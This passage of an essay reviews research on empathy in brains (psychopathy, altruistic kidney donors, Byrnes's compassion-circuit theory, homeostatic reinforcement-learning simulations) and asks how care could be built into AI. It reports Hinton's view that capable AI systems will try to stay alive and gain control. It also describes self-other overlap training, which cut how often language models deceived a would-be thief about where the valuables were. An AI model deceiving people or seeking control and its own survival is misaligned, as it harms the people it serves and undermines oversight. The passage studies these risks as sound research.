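Spinal cord injuries cut off more of the body's signals, but they are difficult to use as a test because many people who have them are in constant pain. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports unusual responses to others' pain, though constant pain could cause these whether or not people feel less of the rest of their bodies.

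### Understanding without concern

People with psychopathy, by contrast, can feel pain and can often tell when someone else does, but the other person's pain doesn't seem to matter much to them. They might have some deficit in bodily feeling, respond weakly to other people's distress, or register the distress and not care.

In 2013, Jean Decety and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of injuries, such as a finger caught in a drawer. Sometimes the men imagined the injury happening to themselves and sometimes to another person. When the 37 men with high psychopathy scores imagined their own injuries, their insula, cingulate and amygdala responded in a fairly typical way. When they imagined somebody else's, the response was abnormal. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy (2025) reports that activity in these regions was positively connected when the men imagined themselves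 in pain and negatively connected when they imagined another person in pain. So the brain systems that represent their own pain seem mostly intact.

Older evidence suggests that the problem lies partly in responding to distress. In 1997, James Blair and colleagues measured how much 36 prisoners sweated when they saw pictures. The 18 with psychopathy reacted less than the others to people in distress but about as much to threatening pictures, so their bodies could evidently produce the reaction.

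People with psychopathy may also respond more strongly when they try to empathise. Harma Meffert and colleagues, including Keysers and Gazzola, scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men as they watched films of hands touching affectionately, hurting each other or pushing each other away. The offenders showed less activity than the other men in brain regions that also responded when the men experienced such touches themselves. When the researchers asked everyone to empathise with the people in the films, most of the difference disappeared.

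That result suggests that motivation matters. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) raise the same question in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, about patients with damage low in the front of the brain, whose behaviour doctors have compared to psychopathy. These patients may be unable to empathise accurately, or able but unmotivated. An ordinary empathy test can't distinguish the two, because someone who makes no effort gets the same low score as someone who tries and fails.

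Among Decety's high-scoring prisoners, those with the most callous and manipulative traits had the strongest response in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, when they imagined others in pain. They may have enjoyed imagining it, but we can't conclude that, because this region responds to many things besides pleasure. Still, the finding shows why a designer can't assume that a machine that represents other people's pain will try to reduce it.

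### Giving a kidney to a stranger

Every year some people donate a kidney to a stranger. The psychologist Abigail Marsh has studied these donors because they seem to be roughly the opposite of people with psychopathy. In 2014, her team compared 19 of them with 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. The stronger the response, the better they were at recognising fear. Studies of psychopathy have found a smaller amygdala and a weaker response to the same expressions.

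Marsh's group then tested whether donors share a stranger's pain. Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2018) put painful pressure on the thumbs of 25 donors and 27 other people, and had them watch a stranger undergo the same thing. At the front of the insula, the donors' responses to their own pain and to the stranger's were more alike than the comparison group's were. Questionnaires had not shown this difference. The study is the best evidence that unusually strong state matching goes with real help that requires sacrifice. But the researchers scanned people who had already donated or decided to, so the decision and what followed could have changed how they reacted to strangers.

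Feeling a stranger's pain strongly still wouldn't explain why someone would undergo surgery for a person who isn't in the room. Donors also seem to value strangers' welfare more. Psychologists measure this by asking how much money a person would give up so that somebody else gets a certain sum. The amount usually falls as the other person becomes less close, roughly according to this formula:

*v* = *V* / (1 + *dN*)

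Here *v* is the amount the person gives up, *V* is the amount they would give up for someone as close as possible, and *N* is the other's social distance, from 1 for the closest person in their life to 100 for a stranger. The discount rate, *d*, sets how fast their generosity declines with social distance. Suppose *V* is $80. With a *d* of 0.05, someone would give up $76 for their closest friend and about $13 for a stranger. With a *d* of 0.005, they would give up about $53 for the stranger.

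Kidney donors have much lower discount rates than other people, apparently because strangers matter more to them. In a 2023 study, Shawn Rhoads and colleagues scanned 77 people, some of them donors, while they made the choices used to measure these rates. Donors differed from the others in regions that represent how much an outcome is worth, including the amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate, where activity followed the value that people placed on others' welfare. The researchers found no sign that the donors used extra self-control to overcome selfishness.

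People with psychopathy and people who donate a kidney therefore differ most clearly in how strongly they respond to distress and how much they value another person's welfare. Neither psychopathy nor kidney donation has been traced to an unusual ability to feel one's own body. The evidence that bodily feeling contributes to empathy is strongest for affective empathy, since dulling someone's pain sometimes dulls their reaction to another person's. Cognitive empathy is largely possible without first-hand pain, as Danziger's patients show, although damage to the insula impairs it. The most direct evidence on empathic concern is still Hartmann and colleagues' helping experiment, in which people with dulled pain were just as willing as others to spare a stranger five shocks.

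## What would it take to copy a caring instinct into an AI?

A designer who wants to copy the brain's caring circuits needs to know what those circuits compute. The best-known proposal of this kind doesn't specify what they compute. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton called for AI with maternal instincts. He expects capable AI systems to try to stay alive and gain control, whatever their other goals. Technology companies hope to keep such systems submissive, but Hinton thinks this will fail because the systems will be much smarter than we are, as Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He would rather they looked after us. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

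That describes a result, but Hinton said at the time that it wasn't clear to him how to achieve it technically (Fanatical Futurist, 2025). He argued that a caring AI would want to keep its maternal instinct because it wouldn't want us to die. This is reasonable for a machine that already cares, since a mother offered a pill that would end her love for her child would probably refuse it, but it doesn't explain how to build the first such machine. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that by October 2026 Hinton was asking whether a protective drive would last in a system that could rewrite its own code.

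The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. A columnist on TechCentral.ie agrees and concludes that machines can at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how they will behave when their incentives change.

The objection is weakest on chemistry. Voles without oxytocin receptors still bond with their mates and care for their pups, and oxytocin seems to matter because it changes how a circuit responds, which a number in a program could also do. The point about physiology is harder to answer, because an animal may use its own feelings to understand another's. The point about incentives is partly right, since a machine that acts kindly only because kindness scores well might stop if the scoring changed. But real chemistry doesn't prevent this either, since hunger can make a virgin mouse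 attack pups.

Hinton would probably reject the contrast between people and machines. *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI has as much subjective experience as we do. Even if he is right, a conscious machine could be indifferent to people. According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton also says that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they are given, not with our well-being. Designers would need a mechanism to change that concern.

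### How could a fixed circuit recognise a sad friend?

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, has almost no knowledge at birth. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail, and it supplies the innate drives. Byrnes thinks these must include the drives behind compassion, and he wants to know how they work in case somebody builds an AI that learns the way a brain does.

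The difficulty is connecting an innate circuit to concepts the brain has to learn. Suppose Nadia realises that her friend Tom is sad. Her cortex represents this as a pattern of activity learned from experience, and the pattern would be different in someone else's cortex. Her genes can't have wired that pattern to a compassion circuit, because they contain no information about Tom. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. Adding a learning algorithm isn't enough to solve it, because the algorithm still needs a signal that indicates when its answer is right.

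*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) illustrates a solution with goslings. A gosling's genes can't describe its particular mother, but they can build a crude detector for large objects that might be a mother. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, whenever the detector responds, it trains a second, more flexible part of the brain to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, leaving the gosling with a learned recogniser for one individual. The recogniser's output arrives along a connection that was there from the start, so a fixed circuit can use it to make staying near the mother rewarding. Byrnes says he hasn't read the research on imprinting closely enough to know whether this is right, but it shows that the problem is solvable in principle.

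Recognising sadness is harder because no crude detector can pick up Tom's feelings. A gosling's brain can check its guess against a large moving shape, but Nadia's brain has no such signal to check its guess against.

### The compassion circuit

Suppose Nadia is working contentedly in a café when Tom comes in, having just failed his driving test for the fourth time. Byrnes proposes that Nadia's brain learns from her own feelings and then briefly applies what it has learned to Tom.

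Circuits in the brainstem respond to simple signs of a person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). He is confident that something like this exists, because almost all animals have innate behaviours towards their own species.

If the flag depended on those signs alone, Nadia could feel compassion only for people in front of her, so Byrnes adds learned predictors. A predictor receives patterns from the cortex and predicts whether a particular signal in the steering system is about to come on. It is then corrected by whether the signal arrives. After enough practice, its prediction alone can switch on the signal, which is why people feel nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. In the same way, a text message from Tom can switch on Nadia's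 flag when he is miles away.

The brainstem also pulls her attention to Tom, which affects what she feels now and what she learns from it. If she kept thinking about her spreadsheet, her predictors might link what they learn to the spreadsheet instead.

Normally, the representation of bodily feelings in her cortex has to match the signals from her body, which indicate that she is warm and well fed. Byrnes suggests that when the flag comes on, her brain stops attending to those signals for a fraction of a second. The representation is then free to settle on whatever feeling best fits her other thoughts. She is thinking about Tom, his slumped shoulders and his driving test, so it settles on disappointment.

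Another predictor reads this and signals displeasure, having learned over years which patterns in Nadia's cortex go with her own pleasure or displeasure. Because the flag is on, the steering system can treat the displeasure as somebody else's. Learning in this predictor is temporarily off, so Nadia's own contentment doesn't count as evidence that the reading was wrong.

Byrnes's proposal requires this predictor to be separate from the ones that learn how a situation affects Nadia herself. His example is a domineering boss called Zoe. One predictor learns that conversations with Zoe are stressful, so it responds when she approaches, even if she is cheerful. A second predictor, which receives only representations of feelings, responds when Zoe seems stressed. A brain with both can distinguish its own anxiety about Zoe from Zoe's anxiety.

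None of this yet gives Nadia a reason to help. For that, Byrnes proposes a setting in the steering system that runs from friend to enemy. If Tom is a friend, his apparent pleasure is rewarding to her and his displeasure is unpleasant. If he is an enemy, the signs are reversed. A burst of arousal when she notices him also scales the reaction according to how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes presents the circuit as a diagram, but a formula captures most of it:

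*r* = *a* × *f* × *p*

Here *r* is the reward Nadia receives, *a* is how important the encounter feels, *f* is the friend-or-enemy setting, from −1 to 1, and *p* is how Tom seems to feel, from −1 for misery to 1 for delight. If *a* is 0.5, *f* is 0.5 and *p* is −0.8, Nadia's reward is −0.2, so seeing Tom is mildly painful. If she buys him a coffee and he cheers up, raising *p* to 0.4, her reward rises to 0.1.

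Suppose that Tom once got her sacked, and *f* is −0.5. Everything up to the readout works as before, so she recognises his disappointment just as well. But her reward is now 0.2, so she enjoys his disappointment, and cheering him up would reduce her reward to −0.1. The same reading of his feelings can therefore produce compassion or spite, depending on *f*.

The bodily account of empathy couldn't easily explain why a person should keep giving weight to a stranger's condition once she learns that it doesn't affect her own. Byrnes's explanation is that an innate circuit supplies the weight. He leaves open what determines the friend-or-enemy setting. One possibility he mentions is that people become friends partly by being around when good things happen, for example by giving food to someone hungry. Atzil and Barrett think infants come to value their carers in a similar way, but in Byrnes's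 account the learning only selects who receives compassion and doesn't have to create it.

### How sure is Byrnes?

Byrnes regards the innate detectors, the learned predictors, and the division into learning and steering systems as rock-solid. He feels "pretty good" about the attention mechanism and the readout, but considers the compassion circuit itself much more speculative and "oversimplified at best."

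In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he gives two fairly weak arguments for the readout. The first is that he notices he feels proudest at the exact moment he imagines a friend being impressed, but he acknowledges that introspection is unreliable about events lasting a fraction of a second. The second is that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. That argument is only as strong as his list of alternatives, and neuroscience has often found mechanisms nobody had thought of.

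He developed the idea further in *Social drives 1* (2025), where he divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. When a friend isn't thinking about you, the circuit produces what he calls Sympathy Reward, a wish for the friend to be happy. When the friend is thinking about you, it produces Approval Reward, a wish for the friend to be happy with you. The two rewards for enemies are pleasure in their suffering and a desire to provoke them. In the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he still describes the theory as a sketch.

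Byrnes thinks a single circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, and that experience determines which dominates. A person learns to want approval if the circuit fires mainly when people look at her or speak to her, and learns more compassion if it also fires when she notices people across a room. Almost everyone an AI assistant deals with is addressing it, so if Byrnes is right, a faithful copy of the circuit might produce much more desire to please than compassion. To prevent this, the designer would have to expose the AI to many people who were unaware of it, or change the circuit.

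### A readout that needs feelings to learn from

The central step of Byrnes's theory comes close to the bodily account, though the theory seems to belong entirely to the circuit-copying route. Ondobaka and colleagues proposed that a brain gives less weight to signals from its own body while it uses its model of that body to understand someone else. In Byrnes's theory, a brief withdrawal of attention serves nearly the same purpose. Both theories hold that a person understands another's feelings using mechanisms that were calibrated on her own feelings.

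The main difference is that in Ondobaka and colleagues' account, the borrowed model predicts what the other person will do, whereas in Byrnes's circuit it feeds into an innate drive that can produce concern, spite or envy.

Danziger's patients had never felt physical pain, yet they responded to other people's pain, especially when they could see or hear the victim's reaction. This suggests that the readout doesn't need first-hand experience of each particular feeling. Byrnes's theory can accommodate this, because the compassion circuit uses a general reading of pleasure and displeasure, which the patients could have learned from hunger, fear or grief. Someone who had never experienced displeasure of any kind but still cared about other people's would be a harder case for the theory, but nobody like that is available to study.

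A machine might be in roughly that position. Suppose a designer copies the whole circuit into an AI whose only innate reward is for writing programs that pass their tests. Its readout would learn which internal patterns go with passing and failing. If the AI saw a hungry child, the readout might signal nothing, or signal displeasure only if the child had also failed a test. To recognise hunger as bad, the AI would need rewards and punishments that resemble ours in some way, which might mean giving it something like a body to look after.

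But an engineer may be able to take a shortcut. Evolution had to use the animal's own feelings because genes can't label examples. An engineer could ask people to describe how they felt in thousands of recorded situations and train the readout on those reports, without giving the machine any feelings. The readout would depend on the quality of the reports, and people don't always know or admit how they feel. It would also model what people say about their feelings, whereas Nadia's readout learned from the signals her feelings produced. I still think training on reports is the more practical option and would make Byrnes's most elaborate step unnecessary. The machine would need only the flag, the readout and the rule that turns the reading into reward.

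It would also need a reward that responds to what it believes. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that most reinforcement learning research doesn't work like this, whereas people can be rewarded or punished by a thought. If Nadia realizes at midnight that her remark must have hurt Tom, she feels bad immediately, although nothing in front of her has changed. In most AI training, the score depends on what the system does or what happens as a result. A machine that felt sympathy only when it saw someone crying would have no reason to care about people it couldn't see.

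### How well does the circuit match the evidence from animals?

The mouse experiments support some parts of the theory better than others. In 2024, Byrnes guessed that the flag for other individuals might be in one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus. Two years later, Sun and colleagues reported that some of this region's cells that are involved in parenting also help mice comfort stressed adults. This gives some support to the general idea that innate circuits deep in the brain respond to other individuals and connect to reward.

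However, those cells don't behave like the flag, which should come on for any mouse in any mood. Sun and colleagues selected their cells because they were active around pups, and the galanin cells in the same region barely respond to ordinary adults. Their activity looks more like a signal that somebody needs care, which would come later in the process. The flag may be a separate group of cells nearby, or mice may detect helplessness without relying on a general detector for mice. The second possibility is simpler and closer to Preston's account of rescue.

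Byrnes suggests the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex for the readout. Carrillo and colleagues found cells in the rat cingulate that respond both to a rat's own pain and to another's. But in Byrnes's theory, the predictor learns from the animal's own feelings and then applies the lesson to others, so the information has to carry over from self to other. In the rats, it did so only in the few cells that clearly responded to both, though it carried over fairly well from another's pain to the observer's own. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because a real predictor might receive input only from suitable cells, but he has to explain how the brain selects them.

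Rodents may not need a readout to help each other. Byrnes concedes that rats might squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and that other rats might simply find the squeak rewarding to hear. That would explain the work he cites in which rats chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that benefited another rat. Such a reward would be easy to copy into a machine, but the machine might then care about squeaks rather than happiness.

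The friend-or-enemy setting fits the animal evidence reasonably well. Prairie voles console cage mates but not strangers, and rats more readily free other rats of a familiar strain. Byrnes found no clear evidence either way on whether rats will go out of their way to make a rat they dislike suffer, so rodents may have a circuit that can weaken compassion but not reverse it. An AI designer would presumably prefer that kind of circuit.

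Comparing sheep with rats suggests that the motive to give care is separate from the mechanism that selects who receives it. According to Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*, mother rats are attracted to pups in general, whereas a ewe becomes attracted to one particular lamb. Yet damage to the same core brain regions makes mothers of both species lose interest in their young. This is roughly what we would expect if the two species share a motive to care but differ in how they recognise whom to care for.

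Comforting also seems to be more rewarding than the simplest version of the circuit implies. If Nadia finds a friend's suffering unpleasant, ending it should only return her to how she felt before. Byrnes observes that people often feel better than that and attributes the extra pleasure to approval. This explanation is less convincing for mice, and Geng and colleagues found that stimulating one branch of the comforting pathway was rewarding to them in itself. Perhaps mammals get a reward for the act of caring as well as relief when it works.

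No experiment has tested the theory's most distinctive claim, that attention briefly withdraws from the body. Researchers could look for this by recording how strongly an animal's insula responds to each heartbeat. If Byrnes is right, the response should drop for a fraction of a second whenever the animal notices another, and preventing the drop should leave the animal able to recognise its companion but less affected by the companion's state. Byrnes suggests starting instead by finding the brainstem's face detector and examining each group of cells it connects to.

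### Would empathy appear without a special circuit?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that most of this machinery may be unnecessary. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that empathy begins as a side effect of ordinary learning. A brain can't wait for every reward to arrive before deciding what to do, so it learns to predict reward from its representation of a situation. If a boy has stubbed his toe several times, his brain has learned that this situation is bad. When he sees his sister stub hers, his representation of the event overlaps with his representation of his own accidents, so the same model predicts that something bad is happening, and he winces. This tendency would arise without being selected for, though natural selection could later strengthen or weaken it.

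If Millidge is right, designers may get some empathy without designing it in. Any AI that learned a model of its own rewards and represented people in much the same way as itself would tend to apply that model to them.

Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that learning would remove the error. When the boy's sister stubs her toe, his own toe doesn't hurt. His brain predicted something bad that didn't happen to him, so the prediction should change. This could happen quickly under the simple update rule that describes how an infant learns about its carer. If the boy first predicts −0.5, the actual result is always 0, and each accident closes a fifth of the gap, his prediction shrinks to about −0.05 after ten accidents. He would go on fearing his own accidents, because those still hurt and his brain can very easily tell his own toe from his sister's.

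*Social drives 1* gives another version of the argument. Imagine an animal that is punished only when it sees a spider, and learns from this to fear knowing that one is nearby. If it closed its eyes, the punishment would stop, and it would soon learn, dangerously, not to worry about spiders it can't see. Byrnes concludes that the generalisation from seeing to knowing has to happen before the reward signal is produced, so that the brain sends a real punishment when the animal believes a spider is near. Learning then confirms the fear. His compassion circuit likewise gives Nadia a real punishment when she believes Tom is unhappy, so she has no error to correct.

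The two agree that a predictor trained on someone's own feelings will also respond to other people's, and Byrnes relies on this for his readout. They disagree about whether this response lasts. Byrnes thinks the brain needs extra machinery to protect it, by switching off learning at the right moments and turning the response into reward.

Church's rats are some evidence for Byrnes. Those that had never been shocked soon got used to a neighbour's shocks, as we would expect if they were unlearning a mistake. The rhesus monkeys that went hungry for days are harder for Millidge to explain. He could reply that a monkey that refuses to pull the chain never sees another shock, so it never learns that the shock doesn't harm it. Mistakes that lead to avoidance can last a long time, as they do in phobias.

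The argument may also apply differently to machines. Byrnes stresses that brains keep learning throughout life, whereas developers often train an AI model and then stop changing it. A model that had mistakenly extended its own rewards to people by the end of training would keep doing so. But the designer would be relying on an error that further training might correct. If the training data included many cases in which people suffered and the model's score was unaffected, training would probably have corrected the error already. I find Byrnes more persuasive here. Millidge's mechanism plausibly explains how empathy started, but a designer who needs empathy to last should build in something that maintains it.

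### Making a language model treat others as itself

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio have tried to create this overlap deliberately. Their method, self-other overlap training, borrows only one feature of empathic brains. It draws partly on the research on kidney donors, whose brains responded to a stranger's pain and to their own in unusually similar ways.

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), they took language models that were already trained and trained them a little more on pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair were almost the same, but one was about the model and the other was about somebody else. The training penalised the model for processing the two differently, according to a measure like this:

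*L* = average of (*s* − *o*)²

Here *s* is the activity of one of the model's internal units when the prompt is about the model, and *o* is that unit's activity when the prompt is about the other person. The average covers many units. If the two prompts produce identical activity, *L* is zero.

To test the effect, the researchers told each model about a house with a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another. Bob, who wants to steal the expensive object and has time to search only one room, asks the model where to look. Before the training, a small model called Mistral 7B sent him to the wrong room in 73.6% of its answers, and afterwards it did so in 17.2%. Two larger models, with 27 billion and 78 billion parameters, misled him every time before the training, and in 9.3% and 2.7% of their answers after it. The training barely affected the models' general abilities, and in a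 simple test they could still keep track of what they knew that Bob didn't.

These are large changes for a method that needs so few resources. But they are evidence about honesty, and a peculiar sort of honesty, since the truthful answer helps a burglar. A person who cared about everyone involved might well lie to Bob to protect the owner. Nothing in the training rewards the model when someone's condition improves, so it has no equivalent of the friend-or-enemy setting in Byrnes's circuit or of the reward that follows.

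A less interesting explanation for the result is also possible. A model asked where it would look for the expensive object would name the right room. If the training makes it process a question about Bob as a question about itself, it will give Bob the same answer, whether or not it has become less willing to deceive people. A better test would use situations where the model and the other person need different things. Suppose the model is told that it is cold and that the person beside it is too hot. If it offers to turn up the heating, it has confused the person with itself. Byrnes's circuit avoids this confusion by keeping the overlap brief and marking the feeling as somebody else's.

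Byrnes's reply to Millidge also raises doubts about how long the effect would last. Most useful tasks require a model to distinguish itself from others, so later training on such tasks might gradually make the two representations distinct again. Researchers could check this by training the models normally for several more rounds and then repeating the test in which Bob asks about the rooms. They could also test for concern directly by offering a model something it has been trained to pursue and seeing whether it takes less when the rest would go to somebody who needs it.

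## Does making an agent vulnerable make it care?

The alternative to copying a social drive is to give a machine something to lose. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) point out that AI researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. A living thing has at least one goal of its own, to stay alive. Man and Damasio propose giving machines the same goal, along with soft bodies and an awareness of their own internal condition. They think this awareness could work much as feelings do in animals, and that a machine with it might care about what it does.

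But a machine could care about what it does without caring about people. *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence*, a 2019 post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, quotes Man and Damasio as saying that a robot with feelings needn't be dangerous, provided it also knows about the feelings of others. They suggest two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy." Including the second rule suggests that they didn't expect the first to reliably produce empathy. Yet the Genetic Literacy Project quotes them as expecting a robot that is concerned with its own survival to discover its basic values "organically". So it is unclear whether a vulnerable robot would develop empathy on its own or need to have it built in.

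In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others argued that most work on artificial empathy was making the problem worse by teaching machines to recognise and respond to feelings without sharing them, roughly the condition of a human psychopath. They concluded that an AI needs both vulnerability and affective empathy. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

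Crable also describes a version of the idea, which Damasio has patented. Programmers pick internal variables to represent the machine's health, and the machine is built to keep them balanced. Undesired actions upset the balance and good actions restore it. But somebody has to decide which actions are undesired and connect them to the variables. If the programmers do that, the machine's "health" is just an ordinary reward.

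O'Driscoll and Dechant go further in *Processed Empathy*, arguing that an entity that cannot die cannot care. Even if they are right, mortality wouldn't be enough to make an agent care, since zebrafish are mortal and eat their own eggs. Simulations can help designers find out what else a vulnerable agent needs in order to care.

### How to make a simulated agent hungry

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a way of giving a simulated agent needs. A number called the drive, *D*, measures how far the agent's internal state is from its ideal value. The agent earns a reward whenever the drive falls:

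*reward* = *β* × (*D* before − *D* after)

The constant *β* sets the scale. In one of Yoshida and Man's simulations, *β* is 100, the ideal energy level is 0, and the drive is the square of the energy level. A meal adds 0.1 to the agent's energy, and each step uses 0.003. An agent at −0.5 therefore earns about 8.8 points by eating, while an agent at −0.1 earns about 1.0. An agent at 0 loses about 0.9, because the meal leaves it too full.

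This is a fairly good model of hunger, since the value of food depends on how much the agent needs it. The agent also gains nothing by starving itself and then eating, because it loses as many points by going hungry as it regains by eating.

### Sharing food with a hungry partner

Yoshida and Man based their simplest simulation on capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. One agent, the possessor, has a constant supply of food and chooses at each step whether to eat or to pass food to its partner. The partner gets hungry but can't take any actions. Each agent's energy is either high or low.

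They calculated the drive as −ln *P*, where *P* is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low energy. This makes the drive about 0.05 for a fed animal and 3.00 for a hungry one. To give the possessor affective empathy, they added part of its partner's drive to its own:

*D* = *D*(self) + *w* × *D*(partner)

Homeostatic coupling adds the partner's drive, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the agent's own drive. Here *w* was 0.5. Suppose the agent with the food is full, with a drive of 0.05, and its partner is hungry, with a drive of 3.00. The first agent's coupled drive is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00, or 1.55. If it passes the food, the partner's drive falls to 0.05 and its own coupled drive falls to about 0.08. This is a reduction of about 1.47, just as if it had relieved its own hunger. Without the coupling, its drive is 0.05 before and after, so it gains nothing by passing the food.

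These figures ignore the 10% chance at each step that a fed animal will lose its energy. Including that chance would give the uncoupled possessor a small reason to keep eating even when full, because passing the food would leave it exposed to that risk.

If both animals are hungry, eating reduces the coupled drive by about 2.94 and passing reduces it by 1.47, so the possessor should feed itself first. If *w* is above 1, it should feed its partner first. So *w* determines how much of its own comfort the agent will give up, and neither animal's hunger changes *w*.

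Yoshida and Man trained possessors in four conditions. Some had no empathy, some had only cognitive empathy (they could see their partner's energy level), some had only the coupling, and some had both. Possessors without the coupling rarely helped, even when they could see that their partner was hungry. Those with the coupling kept both animals fed. The ones that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food very often, while those that could see it passed food more selectively, when the partner was hungry.

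Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two harder environments. In one, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, and an agent whose energy fell too low could no longer move. Occasional accidents also left agents stranded until a partner fed them. The field environment comes closest to their definition of vulnerability, because an agent in bad condition can't repair itself. Vulnerable agents without the coupling did not learn to rescue each other.

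### Learning to read a partner's face

In those experiments, the possessor, or its drive, received the partner's energy level directly. Real animals have to infer how hungry others are from appearances, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent something like a facial expression, a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same decoder to its partner's expressions. This resembles the proposal that people understand others using a model of their own bodies.

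In the row of five squares, the researchers measured how many steps passed before one of the animals starved or overate. They also ran the test with a decoder that had received no training. The averages over 20 runs were:

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 356 | 368 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

The possessors with only cognitive empathy hardly helped. A partner that started at the ideal energy level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so 356 is close to what we would expect if the possessors never fed their partners. The difference between affective empathy alone and both kinds together is less certain, because the error ranges overlap (2,147 ± 558 and 2,625 ± 499).

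Oddly, coupling worked even with an untrained decoder, and Yoshida and Man say they don't fully understand why. Perhaps a random decoder's output still changes with the partner's energy, and in some runs it happens to change in a useful direction. An untrained decoder did not have this effect in the simpler food-sharing test.

The decoder also had an unusually easy task, since both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way. A robot that learned what its own low battery looks like would learn very little about what a frightened person looks like. Its designers could train it on human expressions instead, but then it would no longer be learning about people's feelings from its own body.

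### A simpler agent with removable coupling

It can be hard to tell why a trained neural network does what it does. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) therefore built an agent that doesn't learn, with rules simple enough to inspect completely. The agent imagines the results of each possible plan and scores them by its own predicted internal state. The coupling strength, which Sanyal calls *λ*, has the same role as Yoshida and Man's *w*.

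In a one-step test, the agent had a single item of food, an energy level of 0.55 and a partner at 0.20. It ate the food when *λ* was below about 0.91 and passed it to its partner when *λ* was higher. This threshold is much higher than Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5, but in their experiment the agent holding the food could be full and so lose almost nothing by passing it. Sanyal's agent was somewhat hungry and had only one meal, so it had to count its partner's hunger nearly as heavily as its own before it would give the food up.

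In a longer test, the agent could fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. Without coupling, it fetched the food, ate it and then did nothing while its partner declined, even when it could access its partner's energy level. With coupling, it carried the food across and handed it over at the ninth step. The helper finished with less energy than when it kept the food (0.605 compared with 0.745), while its partner finished with 0.27 instead of 0.02.

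Sanyal then damaged the coupling in agents that helped. Switching it off stopped the helping, and so did feeding it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. After a sham operation that changed nothing, the agents still helped. The rest of the agent was the same each time, so its helping depended on accurate information about its partner reaching its own drive. Repeating the tests 64 times gave identical results, but this only checks that the program has no hidden randomness.

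Coupling didn't always lead the agent to help. Sanyal varied how much energy the agents used and how much they got from food. When energy needs were easy to meet, the agent helped at a coupling strength (*λ*) of 0.25 or more. When they were moderately or very hard to meet, it didn't help at any strength tested, up to 1.0. So greater need made the agent less helpful in this simulation. A designer can't assume that making a machine more fragile will make it kinder, even if it already gives weight to others' needs.

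### The coupling is a social reward

In both sets of simulations, vulnerable agents without coupling did not help, and the designers supplied the coupling. This is a serious problem for the idea that care grows out of vulnerability. If we put the coupled drive into the formula for homeostatic reward, the reward splits into two parts:

*reward* = *β* × (fall in own drive) + *β* × *w* × (fall in partner's drive)

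The second part rewards the agent when its partner recovers. A designer who copied the brain's caring circuits would want to add this kind of social reward, though Byrnes's version has a more complicated way of determining whose recovery counts. Yoshida and Man's experiments therefore show that an agent helps when it gets a reward for helping, and that having needs and seeing that another agent has them too isn't enough to make it help.

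Sanyal rejects this description for the simpler agent because nothing in its score is labelled as the partner's welfare. The partner's hunger changes the agent's own distress, and the agent then plans to improve its own predicted state. Sanyal adds that damaging the coupling stops the helping while the planner stays the same. But removing an ordinary social reward would also stop the helping, so this result doesn't show which description is right. And one of the four quantities in the agent's score is its coupled distress, which includes *λ* times the partner's distress, so a hungry partner lowers the score directly.

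In a more complicated machine, letting another person's distress affect its general bodily state may still differ in practice from adding a separate reward for helping. The distress might also affect what the machine noticed and how quickly it learned, as a bad mood affects a person, while a separate reward might not. Neither study tested whether these effects make help more reliable.

Yoshida and Man also didn't test an agent that has the coupling but no needs. Suppose the possessor ran on mains electricity and its only reward came from its partner's drive. It would have no reason to keep any food for itself. Judging by the formula, it would probably feed its partner at least as well as their agents did. If so, vulnerability's only effect on helping in these worlds would have been to create a competing demand for the food.

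### Where does the weight come from?

Yoshida and Man might reply that their agents did learn part of their empathy, because they learned to read their partner's expressions. Their paper describes this as learning to "read" the emotions of others and then to feel as they feel. This is an achievement, and it means a designer doesn't need to give the agent direct access to another's internal state.

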